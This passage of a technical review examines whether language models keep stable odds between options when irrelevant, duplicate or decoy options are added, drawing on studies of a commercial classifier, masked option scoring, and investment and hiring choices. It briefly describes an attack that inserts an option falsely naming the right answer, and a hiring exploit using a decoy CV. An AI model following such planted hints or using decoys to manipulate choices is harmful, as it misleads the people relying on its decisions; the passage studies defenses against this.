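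An evaluator could instead leave out the phrase "none of the above" and conclude that no listed answer is right whenever all of their raw probabilities fall below a threshold. But a right answer in an unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath", can also have a very low probability, so no single threshold would separate such answers from wrong ones.

When the prompt lists the options, the probability a good model gives to "none of the above" must depend on the other options. Removing Canberra from the options for Australia's capital should sharply raise the odds of "none of the above" relative to "Sydney". This change violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but a model that obeyed that principle here would be wrong.

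### What a fixed ranking cannot explain

A model that scores each option independently of the others can still lose accuracy as distractors are added, fall below chance on "none of the above", and swap ranks with another such model. But adding a distractor to an existing list can't make it more accurate, as with cloze scoring. Among the 17 medical models, accuracy fell with every added distractor on every question set. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, accuracy occasionally rose, but by at most 2 points, which is within sampling error for 300 questions.

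A second limit applies when the distractors are drawn at random. Each added distractor can lower accuracy, on average, by no more than the one before it. A new distractor causes additional errors only on questions where it outranks the right answer and none of the earlier ones do, and such questions become rarer as the list grows. Llama-3.1 8B's results on MedQA fit this limit when the right answer is among the options, with accuracy falling by 9, 6 and 5 points as the second, third and fourth distractors are added.

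It breaks the limit when "None of the above" is the right answer. The model chose the phrase 85.7 per cent of the time against one distractor, 85.8 against two, 78.2 against three and 65.0 against four. Adding the second distractor did not lower the rate, but adding the fourth lowered it by 13 points, a difference of more than five standard errors. The phrase's appeal relative to the distractors must therefore have changed with the list. Perhaps a longer list made the model less inclined to reject every other option, or perhaps the phrase moved to a letter that the model seldom chooses.

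Guo and colleagues came closest to showing that an added option can make an old one more likely to be chosen. They added "I don't know" to a list of three distractors and "None of the above". If each option had a fixed strength, this could only have made the old options less likely to be chosen. Instead, when four small models reasoned in writing about MedQA and MedMCQA questions, they chose distractors 10 to 30 percentage points more often. When the same models answered directly, they chose "None of the above" more often. Either shift would violate regularity if only the list had changed. But the new prompt also told the models to choose "None of the above" only if they could confidently rule out the other answers, and "I don't know" if they were unsure. The models may have been responding to the new instruction rather than the new option, so a test of the option's effect would have to keep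 the instruction the same.

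## A controlled test of Luce's axiom on a commercial decision model

In a study of 299,463 calls to a commercial service called Jev, Rajput and colleagues changed only the list of answer options, whereas adding "I don't know" to the medical questions had also changed the instructions.

TypeSafe AI launched Jev in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), presents it as a model that makes quick decisions for other software and writes no text. A customer can ask several questions about one text in a single call. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) describes three kinds of question: a choice from a list, with probabilities that sum to one; a rating on an ordered scale; and a yes/no question that returns the probability of "yes".

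Almeida says Jev's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration doesn't guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A model could be calibrated on both two-option and three-option lists and still change the odds between A and B whenever a third option appears.

Rajput and colleagues work at AltSlate Labs, not at TypeSafe. They used Anthropic's model Claude to help design the study, write the analysis code and draft the paper. They registered five hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before the first measured call. The main run cost $6.79.

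### What two theories predict for a duplicate

In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed a rival to Luce's theory called elimination by aspects. In this theory, a chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left.

Suppose A is the right answer and B the strongest wrong one. Let a be the total weight of the features that only A has, and b the total weight of those that only B has. Features they share eliminate neither, so the chooser picks A with probability a / (a + b). If we add B′, an exact duplicate of B, the probability of A stays the same because B′ brings no new features. When a feature that A lacks is selected, A is eliminated and B and B′ remain. They are identical, so each gets half of B's original probability.

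Before the duplicate, B′, is added, A has probability p, and the log-odds of A against B are L = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The pairwise log-odds compare A with B alone, and the pooled log-odds compare A with B and B′ together.

As in Debreu's example, Luce's rule keeps the pairwise log-odds at L and lowers the pooled log-odds by ln 2. Elimination by aspects gives the three options probabilities of p, (1 − p)/2 and (1 − p)/2:

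pairwise: ln[p / ((1 − p)/2)] = L + ln 2

pooled: ln[p / (1 − p)] = L

So Luce predicts shifts of 0 and −0.69 nats, and elimination by aspects predicts +0.69 and 0.

### Design of the experiment

The test items included 1,000 customer messages to a bank from BANKING77, which sorts them into 77 purposes, and 1,000 customer requests from CLINC150, which has 150 possible purposes. Another 500 items came from AG News, which has four topics and served as a control. Rajput and colleagues first ran Jev on the full list of labels for each text. They called the right label A and the wrong label with the highest average probability B.

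They then asked Jev to choose between A and B, and compared the result with its choice among A, B and one of five added options:

- a label from another domain, such as a news topic among banking requests
- a random label from the same dataset
- the label most similar to A
- the label most similar to B
- a paraphrase of B, as the duplicate

The test presented options A and B in both orders and each set of three options in all six orders. Averaging over matched orders cancels any preference for the first option.

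Jev's probabilities vary slightly when it receives the same request twice, so a plain before-and-after comparison would find shifts even if the added option did nothing. Let δ be the true shift, and let σ₂² and σ₃² be the noise variances for the two-option and three-option lists. The squared change in log-odds then averages δ² + σ₂² + σ₃². Two runs of the same list differ only by noise, and the square of that difference averages 2σ². Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every list twice and calculated

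y = (change in log-odds)² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

where n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the repeat runs. The noise cancels and y averages δ². The square root of that average is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift. It gives the typical size of the shifts, and shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out.

They measured shifts only on the 647 of 2,500 texts that were "contested", meaning that A and B had each received a probability of at least 0.05 in the first run. Jev rounds probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which makes log-odds very imprecise when an option's probability is close to zero.

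### The effect of one added option

Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than the run-to-run noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats for these comparisons. The average shift in the table pools the two main datasets, with the new option listed last. A positive value favours the right answer. The last two columns cover all BANKING77 items, contested or not.

| Added option | RMS shift, BANKING77 | RMS shift, CLINC150 | Average shift | Probability of the added option | Items whose top answer changed |
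|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another domain | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random, same dataset | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

The first row shows the clearest violation of IIA. The news topic shifted the log-odds between two banking labels by about 0.2 nats, enough to turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.66 or 0.74. The topic carries no information about which label is right, so it doesn't change the question, and rescaling can't explain the shift because it preserves ratios. The average shift is much smaller than the RMS shift because the odds rose on some items and fell on others.

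Shifts of this size matter mainly in close calls. Adding an ordinary option changed the top answer on 5 to 6 per cent of all BANKING77 items and 14 to 16 per cent of the contested ones. Adding a paraphrase changed it on 15 per cent of all items and 31 per cent of the contested ones. Repeating an identical request changed about 1 per cent of top answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Jev, because an item counted as changed if its top answer differed in either of two orders. Some of the changes under a paraphrase would also be compatible with Luce's axiom, since Jev sometimes gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 85.5 per cent with two options and between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent with three.

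A label similar to B took probability mainly from B, which helped the right answer. A label similar to A had no detectable opposite effect. When the researchers replaced the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description, the shifts were at least as large as before, so the names alone don't explain them.

### The paraphrase falls between the two theories

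For the main duplicate test, Rajput and colleagues left out paraphrases that were closer in meaning to A than to B. On the remaining 547 contested items from the two main datasets, the average probabilities were:

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

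The right answer kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the pair's share instead of the predicted half. The pairwise log-odds shifted by +0.365 nats and the pooled log-odds by −0.110. Neither theory met the registered criteria.

Measured against the original predictions, the pairwise figure is 53 per cent of the way from Luce to elimination by aspects, and the pooled figure is 84 per cent of the way. Most of the disagreement disappears once the predictions allow for a paraphrase that is less attractive than the original. The difference between the two shifts is

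pairwise − pooled = ln[1 + P(B′) / P(B)]

This is 0.69 for an equal split and averaged 0.475 here. With this uneven split, Luce's rule predicts shifts of 0 and −0.475, while a rule under which A loses nothing predicts +0.475 and 0. Both of Jev's figures are 77 per cent of the way from Luce's prediction to the other rule's. Weak paraphrases cannot explain the departure from Luce's rule, because the rule predicts a pairwise shift of zero whatever option is added.

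This violation is easier to defend than the one caused by news topics. A paraphrase adds no new possibility, so a good classifier should give the right answer about the same probability as before.

### Up to 255 options

In a second experiment, Rajput and colleagues kept A and B in the first two places and lengthened the list. The distortion increased each time the list doubled in length.

| Options on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
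|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift, unrelated labels added | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift, labels from the same dataset added | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels added | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, labels from the same dataset added | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

(The datasets have fewer than 255 labels, so the longest same-dataset lists include some unrelated ones.)

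A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. Suppose a bank with ten departments decides to forward a message automatically whenever Jev's top probability exceeds 0.8. If the bank later expands the list to two hundred departments and keeps that threshold, it may forward a different share of messages automatically, with a different error rate, even if Jev usually picks the same department.

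Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call had no measurable effect, changing the average probability of A by less than 0.001. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, had already inferred from 10,000 calls that Jev handles questions separately. Hume proposes that Jev processes the shared text once, then handles each question and its answer options in a separate branch. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, and Hume calls the account speculative, but it fits the finding that options on the same list can affect each other while separate questions don't.

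### Two models for comparison

Rajput and colleagues ran two small open models on the contested items. Kev-4B, published by the developer Jared Palmer, scores each option on its own and then rescales the scores. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model, they used hybrid scoring, which puts all the options in the prompt.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
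| Paraphrase, pairwise shift | +0.005 | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase, pooled shift | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255, mostly unrelated | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B's choices fit Luce's axiom almost exactly, so adding duplicate options lowers the probability of its right answers. Its pooled shift is less than the predicted 0.69, but the axiom gives this smaller shift if the average paraphrase has about three quarters of the original's strength.

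Qwen's pairwise shift for the paraphrase also averages close to zero, but only because large shifts in opposite directions on individual items cancelled out. The RMS shift was up to 1.1 nats, so Qwen's odds did not follow Luce's axiom. Qwen was also right on only 55 per cent of these two-option questions, so its odds reflected little knowledge to begin with. The three systems differ in training as well as in how they read the options, and the comparison wasn't among the registered tests, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact ranking.

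Kev-4B lost the most accuracy as the list grew. The paper's explanation is that an independent scorer gives every distractor its own share of the probability. But sharing probability among more options can't change which option scores highest. Kev-4B's accuracy must have fallen because a wrong label outscored the right answer more often once 253 labels were added.

### One yes/no question per option

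Jev's customers can avoid the dependence on the list of options by asking a separate yes/no question about each one. When Rajput and colleagues did this, adding options changed the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by at most 0.02 nats RMS.

Taking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary choice question did, although Rajput and colleagues had predicted no loss of accuracy. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 per cent with this method and 84.9 per cent with the choice question. Ties explain little of the loss, since they occurred in only 3.9 per cent of calls. The more likely explanation is that "yes" can be a correct answer for two overlapping labels, and only a direct comparison shows which fits better. The researchers recommend the choice question for picking an answer and yes/no questions for scores that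 a customer wants to compare across lists.

### How far the results extend

A second group, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness in Jev on a wider range of tasks, including choosing software tools and web-page elements. In *Prism-1*, they added one irrelevant option to each question. Jev's answer moved from one original option to another in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.3 per cent when they repeated the question unchanged. For Mercury Decide, a competing service from Inception, the figures were 3.5 and 0.7 per cent.

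Both groups tested version 1.13.0 of Jev. A later post, TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, announced version 1.14.0 and described small improvements in all areas, but neither study shows whether the new version follows IIA more closely. The larger study also covers only the sorting of short texts under plain labels. Its shifts in log-odds come from the contested quarter of the items and may differ where Jev is confident.

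No human checked the test materials. Claude reviewed 300 of the similar labels and found four that could plausibly be correct answers. Rajput and colleagues estimate that about 15 more remain among the contested items. These would slightly inflate the shifts for similar labels but would not affect the results for news topics.

### Why ignoring the order is not enough

Many developers try to keep the order of the options from affecting a model's answers. This doesn't ensure IIA, because IIA is about adding or removing options, not rearranging them. A perfectly order-invariant model, which gives each option the same probability in every order of a list, could still switch its answer from A to B when C is added.

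Teng and colleagues found the same thing. They trained Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B to answer by letter and sorted the options alphabetically before the model saw them. Shuffling the options before sorting therefore had no effect, but adding one irrelevant option still moved 3.1 per cent of Gemma's answers and 2.2 per cent of Qwen's from one original option to another. Without sorting, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7 per cent. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7 to 8 per cent of answers, so sorting had only fixed one arbitrary order.

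They also prove which rules satisfy both requirements. If every option has a positive probability, the rule must have the form

P(option) = exp(s(option)) / sum of exp(s) over the list

where the score s depends on the text, the question and that one option. Such a rule clearly works, because the ratio of A to B is exp(s(A) − s(B)) on any list. For the converse, take a reference option r and define v(A) as the odds of A against r when only those two are on offer. IIA requires the same odds on the list {A, B, r}, and the same holds for B. The odds of A against B on that list must therefore be v(A) / v(B), and by IIA they are the same everywhere. Setting s = ln v gives the formula.

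A model that reads the whole list might still satisfy the formula if its score for each option happened not to depend on the others, but this is guaranteed only if the model scores each option without seeing the others.

### Prism-1

Prism-1 is Teng and colleagues' way of providing that guarantee in an ordinary language model. The model reads the text and question once. It then reads each option in a separate block, and a mask stops any block from drawing on another. Every block starts at the same position, so the order can't matter. At the end of each block, the score is

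s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

This resembles the yes/no method that lowered Jev's score by 8.7 points, but Teng and colleagues trained their models on 9,100 decisions to score the right option above the others. That training probably explains why Prism-1 loses so little. Without it, Prism-1 got only 28.5 and 32.5 per cent of validation questions right. The next table compares Prism-1 with letter scoring after training on the same data, averaged over five test sets. All figures are percentages.

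| | Gemma 4 12B, letters | Gemma 4 12B, Prism-1 | Qwen3-8B, letters | Qwen3-8B, Prism-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.4 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| Right both before and after a shuffle | 77.8 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| Answers that one shuffle changed | 7.1 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |

Prism-1 also resists manipulation through the list of options. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named a wrong answer as the correct one. In the worst version of this attack, letter scoring followed the false hint on 23 per cent of questions with Gemma and 10 per cent with Qwen. Prism-1 never did, because one option's text cannot affect another option's score.

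Its weakest result was on JevBench, the only test set without training examples, where it trailed letter scoring by about 4 points on both models. Adding a component that compares the options recovered 3.2 and 3.6 points. Teng and colleagues attribute this gain to the component's added capacity rather than to comparison, because irrelevant options still changed none of the answers. But this doesn't rule out comparison, since a component could ignore irrelevant options and still compare plausible ones. JevBench also has only 139 questions, so a few answers could change the result.

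Only the builders of Prism-1 have tested it so far. They say it suits questions where each option can be judged on its own, but not questions that involve "none of the above" or "the odd one out".

### Output layers that discount duplicates

Prism-1 obeys Luce, so it inherits Debreu's problem. A duplicate of a wrong answer takes probability from the right one. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, set out to remove this dilution by changing the last step of the calculation. Their layer measures how similar the options' internal representations are, estimates for each option i how many near-copies it has on the list, counting itself, and subtracts the logarithm of that number cᵢ from its score:

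adjusted score = zᵢ / T − ln cᵢ

Here zᵢ is the original score and T is the temperature. If A has weight 0.6 and B has 0.4, adding an exact copy of B gives c = 2 for both Bs. Each B then has weight 0.2, and A stays at 0.6, as elimination by aspects predicts for a duplicate. This deliberately violates IIA, because the odds of A against B rise from 3:2 to 3:1. A developer has to choose between protecting A from dilution and keeping those odds fixed, because no repair can do both.

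Ahmmed and Tuhin tested the layer on three open models from other developers, using 100 questions in each test. They expanded each question's options with five paraphrases of one wrong answer.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before paraphrases | With five paraphrases | With paraphrases and the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, CLINC150 | 96 | 57 | 74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, BANKING77 | 75 | 43 | 51 |
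| Laya-421M, CLINC150 | 88 | 56 | 56 |
| Laya-421M, BANKING77 | 93 | 69 | 69 |
| Jeva-4B, BANKING77 | 30 | 11 | 12 |

The Qwen model scores each option separately, and Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute its losses to dilution. As with Kev-4B, dilution alone can't lower accuracy, so some of the paraphrases must have outscored the right answer. The layer then helps by lowering their scores, by up to ln 6, or 1.79 nats, for a group of six. It can also penalise options that are similar but distinct. On BANKING77 without paraphrases, it lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 75 to 72 per cent.

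In Laya-421M, the options influence one another before the last step. The paraphrases raised their own scores and also made the right answer's representation resemble those of a group of similar options, so the layer discounted the right answer too. Ahmmed and Tuhin retrained parts of the model with a mask between the options, much like Prism-1's, and used this version only for lists with near-duplicates. With five paraphrases, this raised accuracy from 56 to 74 per cent on CLINC150, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly, but only from 69 to 72 per cent on BANKING77. They did not try the mask on Jeva-4B, which also mixes the options internally.

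A customer could apply the same discount to the probabilities that Jev returns, but this would overcorrect, because adding a paraphrase already takes little probability from the right answer. In the duplicate test, the right answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640 without any correction. Halving the 0.236 and 0.124 in that test and rescaling would raise it to 0.78, much further from the original.

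## Dominated options in investment and hiring choices

Rajput and colleagues could check Jev's answers against the correct label for each message to a bank. A choice between a safe investment and a risky one has no correct answer, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model really prefers one can only check whether its choices are consistent. One long-established check is to add an option that nobody should want and see whether the choice between the other options changes.

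Huber, Payne and Puto introduced this test for people in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the design with phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60, so each has one advantage. The experimenter adds a decoy, for example a phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 55. Brand 2 dominates the decoy because it is both cheaper and rated higher, but Brand 1 does not, because its rating is lower than the decoy's. Huber and colleagues found that such a decoy made people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, called the target, and this is known as the attraction effect.

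Itamar Simonson described a related effect, the compromise effect, in 1989. Adding an expensive phone of very high quality makes Brand 2 the middle option, and people then tend to favour it over Brand 1. The invented shares below show which principles the two effects break.

| Options on offer | Brand 1 | Brand 2 | Added phone | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two brands | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
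| With a decoy that Brand 2 dominates | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.04 | fails | fails |
| With an expensive phone of high quality | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | fails | holds |

The attraction effect breaks regularity because adding an option raises Brand 2's share. The compromise effect always breaks IIA, but it breaks regularity only if the middle option gains enough from Brand 1 to raise its share despite the new competitor. Similarity effects, like the one in Jev, can break IIA without breaking regularity.

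Definitions of the attraction effect vary. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a reversal in the ranking of the two original options, which can happen without either one being chosen more often. Researchers also disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin question its practical significance in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), and some attempts to replicate the effect have failed.

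### Token sampling as a random utility model

Economists often describe a person's choices with a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model samples its next token in exactly this way. Let the total for token i be

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is the token's logit, τ is the temperature and the noise terms εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

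Token i wins if, for every other token j, εⱼ is smaller than (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this for a given εᵢ is a product with one factor for each other token. Averaging over εᵢ, with the substitution t = exp(−εᵢ), gives

P(i | x) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

and 1/K is the softmax formula.

The odds of A against B are therefore exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), so IIA holds within one prompt but not necessarily across two, because the model computes new logits for each. The proof also holds for any set of logits, including those of an untrained model. It lets researchers treat logits as values but doesn't show that those values are stable.

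### Twelve models and a third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open and five closed models available in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. In each prompt, they described two portfolios by expected return (2 to 18 per cent) and standard deviation, a measure of risk (10 to 55 per cent), and asked for the label of the preferred one. To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. They also swapped the labels and averaged the results, which cancels any constant advantage of a label.

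If D is the change in the log-odds of A against B when the third portfolio appears, their IIA index is

I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

The index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. Solving for the change gives exp|D| = 2/I − 1, so an index of 0.5 means the odds changed threefold, for example from 2:1 to either 6:1 or 2:3.

They use the same formula for a label test in which both portfolios are identical, where a value of 1 means that the two labels have equal probability. In their transitivity test, the model compares three portfolios in pairs. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, which a model choosing at random would do half the time.

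The table also includes the logit scale κ, which Buchanan and Foster estimated by fitting each model's choices to

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. One more unit of value raises a portfolio's log-odds by κ nats.

| Model | κ | Label index | Transitivity | IIA index | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2-fold |
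| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.04 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6-fold |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0-fold |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0-fold |
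| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1-fold |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2-fold |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6-fold |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15-fold |

The last column converts each model's average index. Because the index flattens for large changes, the average shift in log-odds is at least as large as this column implies.

All twelve models also scored perfectly on monotonicity, meaning that whenever one portfolio dominated the other, they gave it the higher probability. These models rank portfolios sensibly and almost without cycles, but adding a dominated third portfolio can change the odds between the other two severalfold.

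### Whether the order of preference is stable

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that the instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent. The sizes of the gaps support this for clear preferences. When the open models had to trade return against risk, the average gap between the two portfolios was 4.2 nats. A threefold change in the odds shifts the gap by 1.1 nats, which would seldom put the other portfolio ahead. For pairs that the fitted formula valued equally, the average gap was only 1.8 nats, so a similar shift would reverse more of them. Counting how often the leading portfolio changed would test the conclusion more directly, because the index doesn't record reversals.

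Two of the paper's other results weaken the claim that the order is stable. When the open models had to trade return against risk, the label decided the choice in 14 per cent of cases, meaning that they chose the same label even after the portfolios swapped labels. This happened in 42 per cent of cases when the two portfolios had equal fitted value, and never when one portfolio dominated the other. The transitivity scores come from averages over both labellings, so they suggest more consistent choices than a customer would get by asking once.

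The wording of the prompt can also change how a model ranks the options. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated risk aversion β of 0.009. The estimate fell to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk, when the same information appeared in a compact layout. The first estimate implies that the model would prefer a portfolio with a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 to one with a return of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 40, and the second implies the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B has the best IIA index of the twelve models, so keeping the odds steady when an option is added doesn't guarantee a stable preference in other respects.

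### What the IIA index measures

Models with a strong label bias tend to have a low IIA index, and Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both. But the association is loose. Gemma 2 gives two identical portfolios almost equal probability but has an IIA index of 0.327, while Gemini gives nearly all the probability to one of them and scores 0.802.

The two measures also respond differently to changes in the prompt. In the compact layout, Ministral's label index rose from 0.09 to 0.72, but its IIA index rose only from 0.82 to 0.86. With a more neutral wording, Gemma 2's label index fell from 0.80 to 0.17, while its IIA index stayed at about a third. If label bias were the main cause of the IIA failures, the IIA index should have moved with the label index.

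The logit scale, κ, explains more of the differences in IIA index between the open models than the label index does. Its rank correlation with the IIA index is −0.96, compared with 0.75 for the label index. Both indices depend on gaps in log-odds, so a model that chooses more sharply tends to score lower on both. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, because it has both a large κ and a high IIA index.

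An experiment with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports the role of scale. Buchanan and Foster trained all three to have the same low risk aversion but gave them target scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale increased, the label index stayed above 0.99, while the IIA index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50. If the shifts had grown only in proportion to the scale, the last figure would have been about 0.80 or higher. They suggest that a model with a larger scale responds more strongly to the content of each option and so re-evaluates the old options when a new one appears.

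The index is therefore a poor guide to which model has the steadiest values. Dividing the shift in log-odds by κ gives a rough measure in units of value, each worth about one percentage point of expected return. By this measure, Gemma 4, which has the worst IIA index, has the smallest shift of the seven open models, at about 2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best index, has the second-largest shift, at about 4 points. The conversion may understate Gemma's shift, because very large changes all produce nearly the same index. Even so, the ranking of the models depends on whether the researcher wants steady probabilities or steady values.

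Training can reduce the problem. When Buchanan and Foster penalized label bias and changes in the odds, among other inconsistencies, the IIA index of their nearly risk-neutral model rose from 0.36 to 0.95. The index of a more risk-averse model rose from 0.59 to 0.80, still below the original Llama model's 0.92.

### Decoys in hiring

The third portfolio in that study was worse than both of the others, so it gave no particular support to either. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, used the classic attraction design, in which only one of the original options dominates the decoy. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and choose one candidate for a job with two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

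| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

They repeated this for six jobs, replacing one of the numbers with a university degree for two of them, and averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates. For GPT-3.5, they read the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to sum to one. For GPT-4, they sampled 100 answers per order.

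The decoy raised the probability of choosing the target for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The average rise was larger in GPT-4, whose choice probabilities were often close to zero or one. With the nursing candidates listed in one order, the target's probability rose from almost zero to almost one. These rises violate regularity, so neither fixed strengths nor a similarity effect can explain them.

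A rule that compares ranks within each attribute could produce the attraction effect. On patient care, the decoy ranks between the target and the competitor, which pushes the competitor from second place to third. On clinical decision-making, the decoy ranks last and doesn't change the other two ranks. The target is now first on patient care and second on clinical decision-making, while the competitor is third and first. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* proves that such a rule can produce the effect even if the chooser's attention to the attributes never changes.

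The rest of the hiring results fit this account fairly well. Decoys dominated by the competitor helped it. Decoys worse than both candidates had little effect, as in experiments with people, because they rank last on every attribute. The large shifts in the portfolio study do not necessarily conflict with this, because that study measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, so opposite shifts could not cancel. GPT-4 also showed a compromise effect. Adding a candidate with 1 and 8 years of experience made the target the most balanced of the three and raised the target's probability of being chosen, which violates both regularity and IIA.

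Ranks on the two qualifications can't fully explain the results, however. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when their descriptions used pronouns of the same gender. In GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried a long warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and recommended comparing candidates in pairs. On average, the warning did not significantly change the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for others. They point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by sending a second, weaker CV under another name.

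The candidates were nearly tied by design. In the nursing example, each had nine years of experience. A decoy that settles a near-tie is weaker evidence against stable preferences than one that overturns a clear choice. The effect still matters in practice because employers often choose between finalists of similar merit.

### Consumer products and instruction tuning

Itzhak and colleagues had run the phone test in 2023, along with versions for frying pans, cars and property, to find out whether training a model to follow instructions makes it more prone to human biases. Their score is the share of prompts in which the model chose the target when the decoy was present, minus the share when it was absent. The target was the more expensive of the two original options in some prompts and the cheaper in others.

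| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Score, expensive target | Score, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | no | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | yes | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | yes | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | no | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | yes | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces or strengthens biases. Their decoy-effect results give this mixed support, since only three of the eight scores for tuned models are positive. GPT-4 had the strongest effect, with scores of 0.38 and 0.05, when its prompt included one unrelated example of the answer format.

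A score of zero also doesn't mean that the decoy had no influence. Itzhak and colleagues report that davinci almost always chose the last option. Since the prompts covered every order, a model that always chose the last option would pick the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option ones. Its score would be −0.17, almost exactly what davinci got. The rise to near zero in a tuned model may therefore reflect the loss of this position bias as well as greater sensitivity to decoys.

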